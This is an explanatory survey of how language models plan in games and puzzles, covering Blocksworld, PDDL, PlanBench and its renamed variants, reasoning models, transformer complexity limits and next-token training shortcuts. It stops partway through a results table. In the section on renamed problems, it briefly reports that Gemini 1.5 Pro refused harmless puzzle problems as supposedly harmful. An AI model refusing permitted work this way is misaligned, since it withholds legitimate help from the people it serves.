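# Planning by foundation models in games and sequential decision tasks: why they fail, and how it is measured

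## Planning, games and how a language model is made to play

Planning, in artificial intelligence, means finding a sequence of actions that leads from the current state of an environment to a goal, either before acting or while acting. It is one of the field's oldest problems, and for decades researchers tackled it with purpose-built search programs. More recently they have tried foundation models, which are large neural networks trained once on broad data and then used for many tasks. Most of these are language models, such as the GPT and Gemini families. Early language models could not reliably solve even simple planning tasks, but *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) found that newer ones performed about as well as specialised programs on a demanding set of tasks. Researchers disagree about why the models failed and which failures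 remain, and much of their evidence comes from having models play games.

### States, actions and goals

A *state* is one way the environment could be. In chess, it consists of the position of every piece, whose turn it is, and a few facts about earlier moves. An *action* turns one state into another, and a *goal* is a condition that should hold at the end. The *horizon* of a task is the number of dependent steps between its start and its goal. *Agent Design Space* (Poole and Mackworth, 2023) uses a different term, *planning horizon*, for how far ahead an agent looks when it decides. A greedy agent looks one step ahead however long the task is. An agent trying to reach a location or solve most puzzles has to look ahead a finite number of steps, but it doesn't know the number beforehand.

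A system can choose an action in two basic ways. A *policy* is a rule that maps the current situation to an action without examining alternatives. *Search* examines possible future sequences of actions before choosing. It needs a *world model*, a description of how actions change the environment that is accurate enough to predict what would happen. Good play alone does not prove that a system searched. For example, a tic-tac-toe program that learns by trial and error, and never looks past its own next move, can learn to set traps several moves deep, because training passes the value of the trap back to its estimates of earlier positions.

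Environments differ in how well an agent can predict them. In a *deterministic* environment, such as chess, the current state and the action determine the next state. In a random (or *stochastic*) one, such as backgammon with its dice, they determine only the probabilities of the possible next states. An environment is *fully observable* if the agent can see the whole state and *partially observable* if some of it is hidden, like the cards in an opponent's hand or the rooms of a text adventure the player has not yet entered. Randomness and hidden information can be hard to tell apart. A card drawn from a shuffled deck looks random, for example, but the order of the deck was fixed before anyone drew. Poole and Mackworth judge that hidden information probably complicates an agent's reasoning more than anything else on their list of ten dimensions.

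### A puzzle with three blocks

Blocksworld, the standard toy problem of planning research, is deterministic and fully observable. Some blocks stand on a table, and a robot arm can hold one block at a time. The arm can pick up a block from the table, put a held block down on the table, unstack a block from another, or stack a held block on another. It can lift only *clear* blocks, those with nothing on top, and can stack only onto a clear block.

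Suppose that block C stands on A, that B stands alone on the table, and that the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Six actions suffice:

| Step | Action | Situation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Arm holds C; A and B on the table |
| 2 | Put down C | All three blocks on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | Arm holds B; A and C on the table |
| 4 | Stack B on C | B on C; A on the table |
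| 5 | Pick up A | Arm holds A; B on C |
| 6 | Stack A on B | A on B on C |

No shorter plan exists, since every block has to move at least once and every move takes two actions.

The goal has two parts, A on B and B on C, and the obvious approach is to achieve one and then the other. *BLOCKS WORLD*, a set of undated university lecture notes, shows the result. To get A onto B, the arm unstacks C, puts it down, picks up A and stacks it on B. That takes four actions and completes half of the goal. But B cannot move with A on top of it, so the arm must take A off and put it down, stack B on C, and then put A back on B. The run takes ten actions, four of which cancel each other out.

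Starting with the other half is no better. Stacking B on C is legal and looks like progress, but C is still on A, so A is now at the bottom of a tower of three. The arm has to take B off again to free A.

Planning researchers call this the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, whose MIT thesis (Sussman, 1973) presented HACKER, a problem-solving program that improved with practice. The solution is to interleave the steps for the two goals: clear A, put B on C, then put A on B. TWEAK, an early planner that could do this, began with no order among its steps and added ordering constraints only when one step would undo a condition that another needed. Stacking A on B covers B, which must be clear to be picked up, so picking up B has to come first.

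Even this small puzzle has the feature that makes planning hard. An action can be legal and achieve part of the goal but still be wrong because of something needed later. The rules allow 142 different sequences of six actions from the starting position, and exactly one reaches the goal. Three blocks and an arm have only 22 possible states, but the number rises to about 105 million with ten blocks.

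### Writing the rules down and checking a plan

Researchers usually write such tasks in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which a committee devised for a planning competition in 1998. According to the original manual, by Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, the language is meant to express the "physics" of a domain and to leave out any advice on how to reach a goal. A task comes in two files. The domain file lists the kinds of facts that can be true and the actions that can change them, and the task file lists the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. In PDDL, the action of stacking one block on another looks like this:

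```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?top ?under)
  :precondition (and (holding ?top) (clear ?under))
  :effect (and (on ?top ?under) (clear ?top) (arm-empty)
               (not (holding ?top)) (not (clear ?under))))
```

The words with question marks are variables that stand for any two blocks. The precondition lists what must be true before the action. Here, the arm must be holding the upper block, and the lower block must be clear. The effect lists what becomes true and, after each "not", what stops being true. Facts not listed in the effect stay the same. The last entry in the effect, which makes the lower block no longer clear, causes the trouble in Sussman's puzzle.

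Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues (2023), in *PlanBench*, a set of such tasks for testing language models, give the usual mathematical form. A classical planning problem is a triple P = ⟨D, I, G⟩ of a domain D, an initial state I and a goal G. If a state *s* is the set of facts that are true in it, then each action *a* has a set of preconditions pre(*a*), a set of facts it adds, add(*a*), and a set it deletes, del(*a*). The agent may take the action only if every member of pre(*a*) is in *s*, and the next state is then

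*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

that is, the old facts without the deleted ones, plus the new ones. A plan is valid if each of its actions is allowed when its turn comes and the last state contains everything in G.

A *validator* is a program that does this bookkeeping. Most researchers use VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox (2004) first built to check the several thousand plans that entrants produced for the third International Planning Competition. It starts from the initial state, checks the first action's preconditions, applies its effects, and goes on to the next action. If step 2 is left out of the six-action plan, the validator rejects the plan at its second action, because picking up B requires an empty arm and the arm is still holding C. A plan with only the first four actions of the ten-step run also fails, because every action is legal but B is not on C at the end.

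The validator accepts any valid plan that reaches the goal and does not compare it with a model answer. In one example that Valmeekam and colleagues print, GPT-4 moved a block unnecessarily and used six actions where four would have been enough, but the plan still counted as correct. Planning researchers call this standard *satisficing*, as opposed to *optimal* planning, which accepts only plans that minimize a chosen measure, such as the number of actions.

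Checking plans outside the model matters because language models lack the guarantees of classical planners, the search programs that solve PDDL tasks. These planners typically guarantee that any plan they return is valid, and many will find a plan whenever one exists, given enough time and memory. Corrêa and colleagues therefore ran VAL on every plan that a model wrote and discarded those that failed.

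### From text to moves

A language model produces text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given all the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product,

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

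where each factor is the probability of one token given those before it. In the basic procedure nothing ever goes back to change a token. If the model begins its answer to the three-block puzzle with "pick up B", that action stays in the plan, and the rest has to make do with it.

A *reasoning model* loosens this constraint. Its developer trains it further with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to a good result, until it writes a long intermediate text before it answers. In that text, which can be tens of thousands of tokens long, it can try a plan, follow the consequences, notice a mistake and start over. Only the final answer goes to the validator. Corrêa and colleagues read some of this text from Gemini 3.1 Pro and found that in Blocksworld the model often used a well-known method, which is to put every block on the table and then build the goal from the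 bottom up. This method takes more moves than necessary on many tasks, but it gives the shortest plan for Sussman's puzzle. It also avoids the conflict between the two halves of the goal, so a model can solve the puzzle without considering that conflict.

In a planning test of this sort the model writes the whole plan at once, but in a game it usually acts step by step. A language model can only take in a prompt and return an output, so it needs software, called the *harness*, to connect it to the game. The harness turns the state of the game into an observation the model can process, such as a sentence, a grid of characters or a screenshot. It puts this observation into a prompt, along with the goal, the permitted actions and some record of what has happened so far. The model replies with text, the harness finds the action in it and passes it to the game, and the game moves to a new state.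 This loop then repeats, and a long game can take thousands of rounds.

A model that acts step by step can change course because it receives the result of each action before choosing the next. But the history grows with every step, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text, known as its context limit. In a long game, the harness therefore has to drop old observations, keep notes, or have the model summarise the history, which practitioners call *compaction*. After compaction, the model no longer has access to details the summary left out.

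A game score measures a model and its harness together, because choices made in the harness affect the result. Even in PlanBench, where there is no game to run, Valmeekam and colleagues had to tell models to put each action on its own line so that a program could read them, and they marked an answer as wrong if no plan could reasonably be extracted from it. A game harness involves many more choices, including whether the model sees a picture or coordinates, whether it is told that a move was illegal, and whether it can write and run code.

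### How AlphaZero does it

Game-playing programs that worked quite differently from language models beat the best humans at chess and Go well before language models could play either game properly. These programs are built around *tree search*. The present state is the root of a tree, each legal action is a branch to the state it would produce, and each of those states branches again. If every state has *b* available actions, there are *b*ᵈ possible sequences of *d* actions. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so there are more than two trillion possible sequences of eight half-moves. No program can examine them all, so it must choose which branches to explore and judge positions without playing them out.

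AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned both by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and returns two things: a probability for each move, which amounts to a policy, and an estimate of who will win. The search then runs in rounds. In each round it walks down the tree from the present position, at every step choosing the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(*a*) + *c* · P(*a*) · √N / (1 + n(*a*)).

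Here Q(*a*) is the average result found so far below that move, P(*a*) is the network's probability for it, N is the number of visits to the current position, n(*a*) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and *c* sets the balance between the two terms. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that have a high probability from the network but that the search has hardly tried. When the search reaches a new position, the network estimates the result from there, and this estimate is used to update the averages back up the branch. After some hundreds of rounds, AlphaZero plays the move it visited most. In training, the network learns to predict both the outcome of the search and the result of the game.

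AlphaZero has a policy, an evaluation, an exact world model (the rules of the game), and a search procedure that always compares alternatives, but it must be trained separately for each game. A language model uses the same network for chess, Blocksworld and a newly invented game, but no part of it is built to search. If it compares alternatives, it must do so in the network's internal computations, in the text it writes, or with an outside program.

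### Why researchers test with games

It is hard to tell whether a model answering an everyday planning question is planning or retrieving. A model asked how to organise a wedding can assemble a sensible answer from the many wedding plans in its training data, and nobody can say exactly which answers are wrong. Games and formal puzzles avoid much of this difficulty. Their rules determine whether a move is legal and whether the player has won, so a program can score thousands of attempts without human judges.

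Researchers can also adjust the difficulty. The usual Blocksworld tasks in PlanBench have at most 5 blocks and need at most 16 steps, whereas Corrêa and colleagues used up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps under the same rules. A generator can also produce new tasks that cannot have been in any model's training data, and the same team made 45 for each of its eight domains. But a model may still have learned a general method for solving new Blocksworld tasks, because the game has been in textbooks for half a century. Some benchmarks therefore invent whole games, including ARC-AGI-3, which gives the player no instructions.

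Researchers explain failures on such tests in four main ways. Some argue that language models recall plans, or fragments of plans, from similar tasks in their training data instead of making their own. Others argue that the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, and its training on next-token prediction leave models poorly equipped to look ahead. A third explanation is that models find sound plans but make small errors in carrying them out, and these accumulate over many steps. A fourth is that models may plan competently when they know what actions do, but fail when they must first find that out.

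## The view that language models recall plans instead of making them

Subbarao Kambhampati and his group at Arizona State University have made the fullest case that language models recall plans instead of making them. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) describes what these models do as "approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns a stored record exactly, a language model builds a likely continuation word by word from patterns in its training text. It can therefore produce new text, but it may not reproduce exactly even a text it was trained on. Kambhampati sees nothing in this process like the search that planning often requires.

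Kambhampati divides planning into two jobs. The first is knowing which actions exist, what they require and what they change, along with common recipes for getting things done. The second is assembling that knowledge into a sequence that works, which means handling conflicts like the one in Sussman's puzzle. He grants that models are good at the first job, since the web is full of such knowledge, but he thinks people mistake this for an ability to do the second.

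Kambhampati also does not think a model can fix its bad guesses by checking them. Checking a plan is usually far easier than finding one, but that only helps a system that actually works through the plan's steps. If a model retrieves its verdicts the same way it retrieves its plans, it will approve bad plans and reject good ones. In two studies from his group, self-checking made results worse. A person who keeps asking the model to try again until the plan is right is doing the checking for it. As a remedy, his group proposes LLM-Modulo, in which an external verifier checks the plans.

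### What PlanBench measures

The group began testing GPT-3 on planning problems in the summer of 2022 and released the first version of PlanBench that year. The benchmark grew to about 26,000 prompts in two domains, Blocksworld and Logistics (delivering packages by truck and aeroplane). Most of the well-known scores come from a fixed set of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks.

These problems are fairly easy for people. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave 50 participants one problem each, and 39 of them wrote a valid plan. 35 of those plans were as short as possible.

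PlanBench has eight kinds of task, and only the first two in the table below are actual planning problems. Valmeekam and colleagues reported the scores in the table in 2023 for GPT-4 on Blocksworld, with solved examples in the prompt.

| Task | What the model has to do | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan generation | Write a valid plan for a new problem | 34.3% |
| Cost-optimal planning | Write the cheapest valid plan | 33% |
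| Plan verification | Judge a plan and name the fault if there is one | 58.6% |
| Plan execution | Give the state that follows from a list of actions | 31.8% |
| Goal reformulation | Solve the example problem again with its goal reworded | 58–87% |
| Plan reuse | Solve a problem that needs only the first part of the example plan | 65.3% |
| Replanning | Make a new plan after an unexpected change | 48.1% |
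| Plan generalisation | Extend the pattern of the example plan to a new problem | 28.2% |

GPT-4 did best on tasks where the prompt already contained all or most of the answer, as would be expected if language models recall plans instead of making them. The gap was larger for InstructGPT-3, an older model, which solved 6.8% of the new problems but 77.8% of those that repeated the example with the parts of its goal in a different order.

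The plan execution score suggests another explanation. The model only had to apply rules given in the prompt, without choosing anything, and it was right less than a third of the time. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) attributes Blocksworld failures partly to poor state tracking and partly to step-by-step prompts that push models along a single line of thought when they need to backtrack.

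Poor tracking can't explain every failure, however. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues also graded GPT-4's plans under much more lenient rules, which ignored all preconditions and everything that an action makes false. A plan fails under those rules only if some part of the goal never becomes true. About 39% of the plans still failed.

### The same problems under other names

Low PlanBench scores alone can't show whether a model is recalling plans or just planning badly. The group's main tool for telling these apart is *obfuscation*, which replaces the names in a problem with misleading or random ones but keeps its logic the same. In Mystery Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", "unstack" becomes "feast" and "stack" becomes "overcome". A clear block has "province", a block on the table has "planet", and an empty hand is "harmony". The six-step solution to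 Sussman's puzzle then reads: feast C from A, succumb C, attack B, overcome B from C, attack A, overcome A from B.

The prompt still contains every rule. To attack an object, for example, the player needs province and planet for that object, and harmony. If φ is the renaming, then

*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ solves P exactly when φ(*a*₁), …, φ(*a*ₙ) solves φ(P),

because every precondition and effect has a new name and is otherwise the same. For a classical planner the two versions are the same problem. Drew McDermott brought the trick into the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing planners did not depend on knowledge of particular domains.

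GPT-4's success depended almost completely on the names. Without a solved example, it solved 210 of the 600 ordinary problems, 1 of the 600 Mystery problems, and none of a third version that used random strings. With a solved example, it solved 206, 26 and 12. When the example also tracked the state after every action, it solved 54 Mystery problems, or 9%. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that any success the models had at planning was probably due to pattern matching, since reasoning "should be robust to name change".

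Two later results support this view. In 2024 the group gave GPT-4 a prompt that explained how to translate the renamed terms into ordinary Blocksworld terms, so that it could translate the problem, solve it and translate the answer back. It solved only 10% of the problems. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) reports that a language model fine-tuned to write plans produced no valid plans for the renamed problems. It tended to answer with the original Blocksworld actions instead of the new terms. This is an especially clear example of recall, although the model's narrow extra training makes it an extreme case.

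### Worked examples in the prompt

If a model only lacks the right method, showing it the method should help. *Chain-of-thought prompting* tries to do this by putting solved examples, with their intermediate steps written out, before the new problem. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested how well models apply the methods shown in such examples to other problems.

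The prompts varied in generality. The broadest just added "let's think step by step". Another explained how to check each action in any PDDL problem. A third taught the general Blocksworld method of clearing every block onto the table first. A fourth taught only how to build one tower from blocks that already lie on the table, which requires little more than reading the goal from bottom to top. The examples used towers of two or three blocks, and the test problems had up to 20 blocks.

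On 261 of these simple tower problems, the scores were as follows:

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21% | 10.3% |
| Checking actions in any PDDL problem | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| General Blocksworld method | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Method for single towers only | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

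The general Blocksworld method gave GPT-4 most of the gain it got from the narrowest prompt, and Claude 3 Opus did better with the general method than with the narrowest prompt. These results do not fully support Stechly and colleagues' conclusion that only the narrowest prompt works well. Their stronger finding is that, with every prompt they used, accuracy fell steeply as the towers grew taller than those in the examples, although the method stays the same at any height.

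Performance declined similarly in two other tasks, joining the last letters of a list of words and simplifying long arithmetic expressions. In the letter task, the models still produced the right letters but in the wrong order or number, as if they had learned what an answer looks like but not the procedure for finding it. The models did much better at tracking whether a coin was heads up after a series of flips, with accuracy staying above 90% until about 31 steps.

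The researchers also used the arithmetic task to check whether small errors had just accumulated. Every operation in the task was one of 118 single-digit sums, and every model tested on those sums got all of them right. The researchers concluded that the models had failed to learn the procedure from the examples. But a model that can do each sum in isolation may still copy a long expression wrongly or simplify the wrong bracket, and the check did not cover these errors.

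### The first reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. About a week later, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported the model's results on PlanBench ("LRM" stands for large reasoning model). The table gives scores for prompts without a solved example. Fast Downward is a classical planner.

| System | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
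|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59.3% | 0% |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-mini | 56.6% | 19.1% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |
| Fast Downward | 100% | 100% |

The best score on ordinary Blocksworld nearly doubled from GPT-4 to LLaMA 3.1 405B, but the Mystery score stayed close to zero. o1-preview raised both scores. In case the Mystery vocabulary had leaked into its training data, the group made a new version that used random strings instead, and o1-preview still solved 37.3% of the problems. A follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), reports a similar gap in a second domain, with scores of 94% under the ordinary names and 52% under new ones.

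The model solved only 23.6% of 110 ordinary problems with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest plans took 20 to 40 steps. Most of the problems it solved needed fewer than 28 steps. The early version tested seemed to have a cap on its intermediate text, which may have lowered its scores.

Valmeekam and colleagues also changed 100 problems to make their goals impossible. o1-preview correctly labelled 27 of them impossible. It returned an empty plan without explanation for 19 and a full plan, which had to be wrong, for the other 54. When the problems used random names, it also labelled 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. Running o1-preview on 100 problems cost about $42, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward solved each problem in about a quarter of a second on a personal computer.

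All of these figures are out of date. The newer models that Corrêa and colleagues tested performed about as well as specialised planners on problems many times larger.

### What the intermediate text means

The group's 2024 paper treated o1 as a new kind of system, calling it an "approximate reasoner" and earlier models approximate retrievers. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) then proposed an explanation for why such models do better. During reinforcement learning, a verifier checks each final answer, and training makes all the text that led to a correct one more likely. The verifier used to work outside the model, but the group describes this training as "compiling the signal from the verifier into the model parameters".

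On this account, the intermediate text does not have to be a record of reasoning. It only has to make a right answer more likely. If T is the task and PA is the added text (for "prompt augmentation"), the requirement is

P(Sol(LLM(T + PA), T)) > P(Sol(LLM(T), T)),

where LLM(*x*) is the model's output for the input *x*, and Sol(*y*, T) means that *y* solves T. Nothing in this formula requires PA to make sense to a reader. Kambhampati and colleagues call the idea speculative.

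Their main evidence comes from Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*. Nobody can check the rambling text of a large commercial model line by line, so the team trained small models, with about half a billion parameters, on a task where they could. The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. The training text came from A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of cells it has reached but not yet explored and always explores the cell *n* with the lowest

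f(*n*) = g(*n*) + h(*n*).

Here g(*n*) is the number of steps from the start, and h(*n*) is what the distance to the goal would be without walls. The models learned to write out this search, cell by cell, and then the path. A program replayed each search to check whether A* could have produced it.

The models often found a correct path after writing an invalid search. The team then trained other models on swapped data, in which each maze came with the search from a different maze. These models were about as accurate, and in some cases more accurate, including on kinds of maze that were not in the training data. Kambhampati and colleagues add that mixing correct and swapped searches gave worse results than using either kind alone, and they suggest that a consistent pattern matters more than a meaningful one. They also cite the journal version, by Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2026), in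 which further training with reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the paths without necessarily making the searches more valid. When a maze had no walls, so that A* would have needed almost no work, models often wrote extremely long searches and failed.

These were small models trained on a single task, and evidence from other work is mixed. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between reasoning and answers in synthetic school mathematics. Invalid reasoning accompanied 0.5% of correct answers on problems with 15 operations and 31.6% on problems with 23. But clean reasoning in the training data substantially improved accuracy on unfamiliar problems, so the content of the reasoning did matter in that setting.

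There is no dispute about how much intermediate text helps. On *BANGLAPLAN* (2026), a test of planning under constraints in Bangla, the same 27-billion-parameter network scored 80.3% with intermediate text and 30.9% without it. *State over Tokens* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that the text is an important part of the process that produces the answer but not a faithful explanation of that process. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026), as its title suggests, resists drawing a line between imitated and real reasoning.

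Kambhampati accepts the newer models' results but still holds to the retrieval account. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), he placed reasoning models between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He compared their intermediate text to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that the company's model reasons as a human would, and argued that it is more useful to study what models can do.

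Even if Kambhampati is right about the text, models may or may not be planning. If the text is an unreliable record, researchers can't cite a sensible passage as proof that a model planned or a garbled one as proof that it didn't, because the network may be computing something the text doesn't describe.

### Does failure under new names rule out planning?

The argument from Mystery Blocksworld assumes that a system that really plans will do equally well whatever names the problem uses. This is true of Fast Downward but not of people. In 1985 the psychologists Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon compared versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, that had the same structure but different cover stories. On average, people took 16 times as long on some versions as on others. This difference does not show that they planned only in the easier versions.

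Familiar names can help a real planner by making the rules easier to understand and the current state easier to remember. Misleading names can cause failures other than bad planning. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, refused to answer the Mystery problems on the grounds that a response would be harmful. Random strings avoid that problem, but they are still easy to confuse with one another.

The size of the drop also matters. People in the Tower of Hanoi study slowed down, whereas GPT-4's success rate fell from 35% to almost nothing and barely recovered when it was given the translation. A patient person could use the same translation to turn the problem back into one about blocks. The group's study of people used only the ordinary names, so it offers no direct comparison, but it would be surprising if people did as badly as GPT-4. The results are good evidence that the 2023 models' success depended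 on familiar wording, but weaker evidence that the models did no planning at all.

If failure under new names is evidence of recall, then o1-preview's 37.3% success rate on problems renamed with newly generated random strings is evidence against it, because the training data could not have contained those plans in those words. Someone who holds the recall view can reply that the model recalled a method rather than a plan. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) describes a possible example. Summaries of Gemini's intermediate text on a large Blocksworld problem show it tracing which blocks were on top of the one it needed and listing them for removal. The paper suggests that Gemini knew to look for towers from prior knowledge of Blocksworld rather than from the jumbled list of facts in the prompt.

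Someone who remembers a textbook method and applies it correctly to a new problem is planning in the ordinary sense. Under Kambhampati's stricter standard, a shortcut counts as reasoning only if the system can also establish from first principles that its answer is correct. That standard may also exclude much human planning, since more than a fifth of the people in his group's study failed to produce a valid plan.

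Renaming alone can't settle this disagreement, even with the newer models on which Corrêa and colleagues repeated the test, because renamed Blocksworld keeps the same rules. A model that matches the new names to the original ones can use whatever it has learned about stacking blocks. To rule that out, researchers have to change the rules as well as the names.

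## The view that the transformer and its training limit look-ahead

Language models may recall plans because they have little ability to look ahead. Researchers suspect this for three reasons. A transformer does a limited amount of step-by-step computation for each token it produces. Training it to predict the next token may teach it shortcuts instead of look-ahead. Even where a transformer could in principle carry out a search, training may fail to produce one that does. The evidence includes mathematical proofs and experiments on very small networks, and much of it predates reasoning models.

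### A fixed number of layers

A transformer computes in layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every token at the same time and passes the results to the next layer. Within a layer, a mechanism called *attention* brings in information from other tokens. The developer chooses the number of layers, such as 36 in GPT-2 Large, and that number is the same for easy and hard questions. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the previous step, the whole chain has to fit within those layers.

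In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a *threshold circuit* of constant depth can do anything a transformer can do in one pass, assuming that the numbers inside the network have on the order of log *n* bits of precision for a text of *n* tokens. That is enough precision to record a position in the text but not to pack the whole text into a few numbers. Each gate in a threshold circuit checks whether at least, or at most, *k* of its inputs are 1. Constant depth means that the number of gates may grow with the length of the input, at most polynomially, but the longest chain of gates does not. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results still tend to place transformers that answer without intermediate text in this class.

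Merrill and Sabharwal include AI planning in their list of problems that such a transformer cannot solve perfectly. This limit is hardly specific to transformers, since no known program, including Fast Downward, solves every planning problem efficiently. A more informative example is *reachability*, the problem of deciding whether a route leads from A to B, given a list of one-way links between points. An ordinary program can solve this in time roughly proportional to the number of links, but a transformer of fixed depth can't solve it for graphs of every size unless TC⁰ is much larger than complexity theorists believe. Planning involves many such questions. In Blocksworld, for example, finding which clear block stands above a buried one requires following a chain of "on" facts.

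The theorem applies only to inputs that are large enough, and *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) calculates how large. Once a transformer has computed which points lie within four steps of each other, it can join pairs of these routes to cover eight steps, so the depth it needs grows only with the logarithm of the graph's size. By the paper's calculation, 32 layers are enough for graphs of up to 128 points and 80 layers for graphs of up to 2.1 billion, so every two extra layers double the size of graph the transformer can handle.

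Depth alone is therefore unlikely to explain why models failed on puzzles with three to five blocks. But these figures are for graphs written out in full. A planning prompt gives only the rules, and the graph of possible states can be far larger than the prompt. Ten blocks, for example, have 105 million possible states.

### What written steps add

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyses models that read their own output, which the 2022 theorem does not cover. Such a model runs all its layers again for each new token and can build on what it wrote in earlier ones.

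Let CoT(t(n)) be the problems that some transformer can solve after writing t(n) tokens, and TIME(t(n)) those that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)).

In other words, the text can serve as a computer's memory, with one token for each step of the computation. How much this adds depends on how much the model writes:

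| Tokens written for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can then do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Little more, and still not reachability |
| About *n* | Simulate any machine with a fixed number of internal states |
| About *n*² | Solve reachability |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time |

The limits in the first two rows again depend on standard conjectures. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof for a simplified transformer whose attention picks out one position at a time. To solve reachability on a graph with V points, E links and no cycles, this transformer must write at least on the order of E log V tokens. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues more broadly that some problems need long sequential computation whatever the hardware, and proves this for certain decision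 tasks with random outcomes.

These results are theorems about what a model could achieve with the best possible weights. They hold whatever the training method, so a reasoning model that has to answer immediately has the same limit as any other model. But reasoning models usually write thousands of tokens before answering, which removes this limit. The proofs do not establish whether training will find the right weights.

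### A shortcut in next-token training

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) argues that next-token training may never teach a model to predict the right next token. This differs from the common criticism that small errors accumulate as a language model generates text.

Their argument turns on a difference between training and use. In use, a model continues from its own earlier output. In training, it continues from the correct answer so far, a procedure known as *teacher-forcing*. For a prompt *q* and a correct answer r₁, r₂, …, training maximises

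Σᵢ log P(rᵢ | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁).

The test task is finding a path in a *star graph*, in which *d* arms of equal length lead out from a central node. The prompt lists all the links in random order, then the start (the centre) and the goal (the end of one arm). The model has to write the path. Suppose that three arms leave node 7:

- 7 → 3 → 12 → 5
- 7 → 9 → 1 → 14
- 7 → 20 → 8 → 2

If the goal is 14, the answer is 7, 9, 1, 14. In training, the model faces these predictions after the start node:

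| Answer so far | Next node | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | Work out which of the three arms ends at 14 |
| 7, 9 | 1 | Find the only link that starts at 9 and copy its other end |
| 7, 9, 1 | 14 | Find the only link that starts at 1 and copy its other end |

Only the first prediction needs look-ahead. The others need a simple copying rule that ignores the goal, and the model learns this rule quickly. It then gives every later node a probability of nearly 1. If it can't tell the arms apart, the best it can do for the first node is to give each of the *d* neighbours a probability of 1/*d*. Its loss on each example is then

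−log(1/d) − log 1 − … − log 1 = log d,

and the probability that it writes the whole path correctly is (1/d) · 1 · … · 1 = 1/d. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the copying rule the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its trainer.

The task has an easy solution. Only one link leads into each node on an arm, so a model could start at the goal and trace the path backwards without making any choices. It could have learned to do this from the later nodes of the answer, because the backward path passes through them. Once it predicts those nodes by copying, however, it learns nothing more from them. It must then learn the solution from the first node alone, which it gets right only if every backward step is right. If the model could try |C| different operations at each of *l* steps, there are |C|ˡ combinations, and a partly correct one gets no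 credit. Bachmann and Nagarajan state this as a proposition under listed assumptions, but they describe their overall case as empirical and conceptual, without a formal proof. They also concede that the star graph may be an exception, because its solution repeats one operation and a learner biased towards repetition would have only |C| possibilities to try.

The researchers trained three networks on 200,000 graphs of each type: a small transformer, GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. All three scored close to 1/*d* or below on new graphs. When the researchers supplied a random neighbour of the start as the first step, the networks nearly always followed that arm to its end, even when it was the wrong arm. None of the three learned to do this on graphs with 20 arms. Since Mamba failed too, the problem seems to be the training rather than the transformer.

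The table gives GPT-2 Large's accuracy under four kinds of training. Path lengths count the start node.

| Graph | Chance | Standard | First node only | Teacherless | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, length 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 50.2% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 arms, length 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 50.4% | 0% | 99.9% |
| 5 arms, length 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 18.9% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 arms, length 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 10.4% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
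| 20 arms, length 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 0% | 99.9% |

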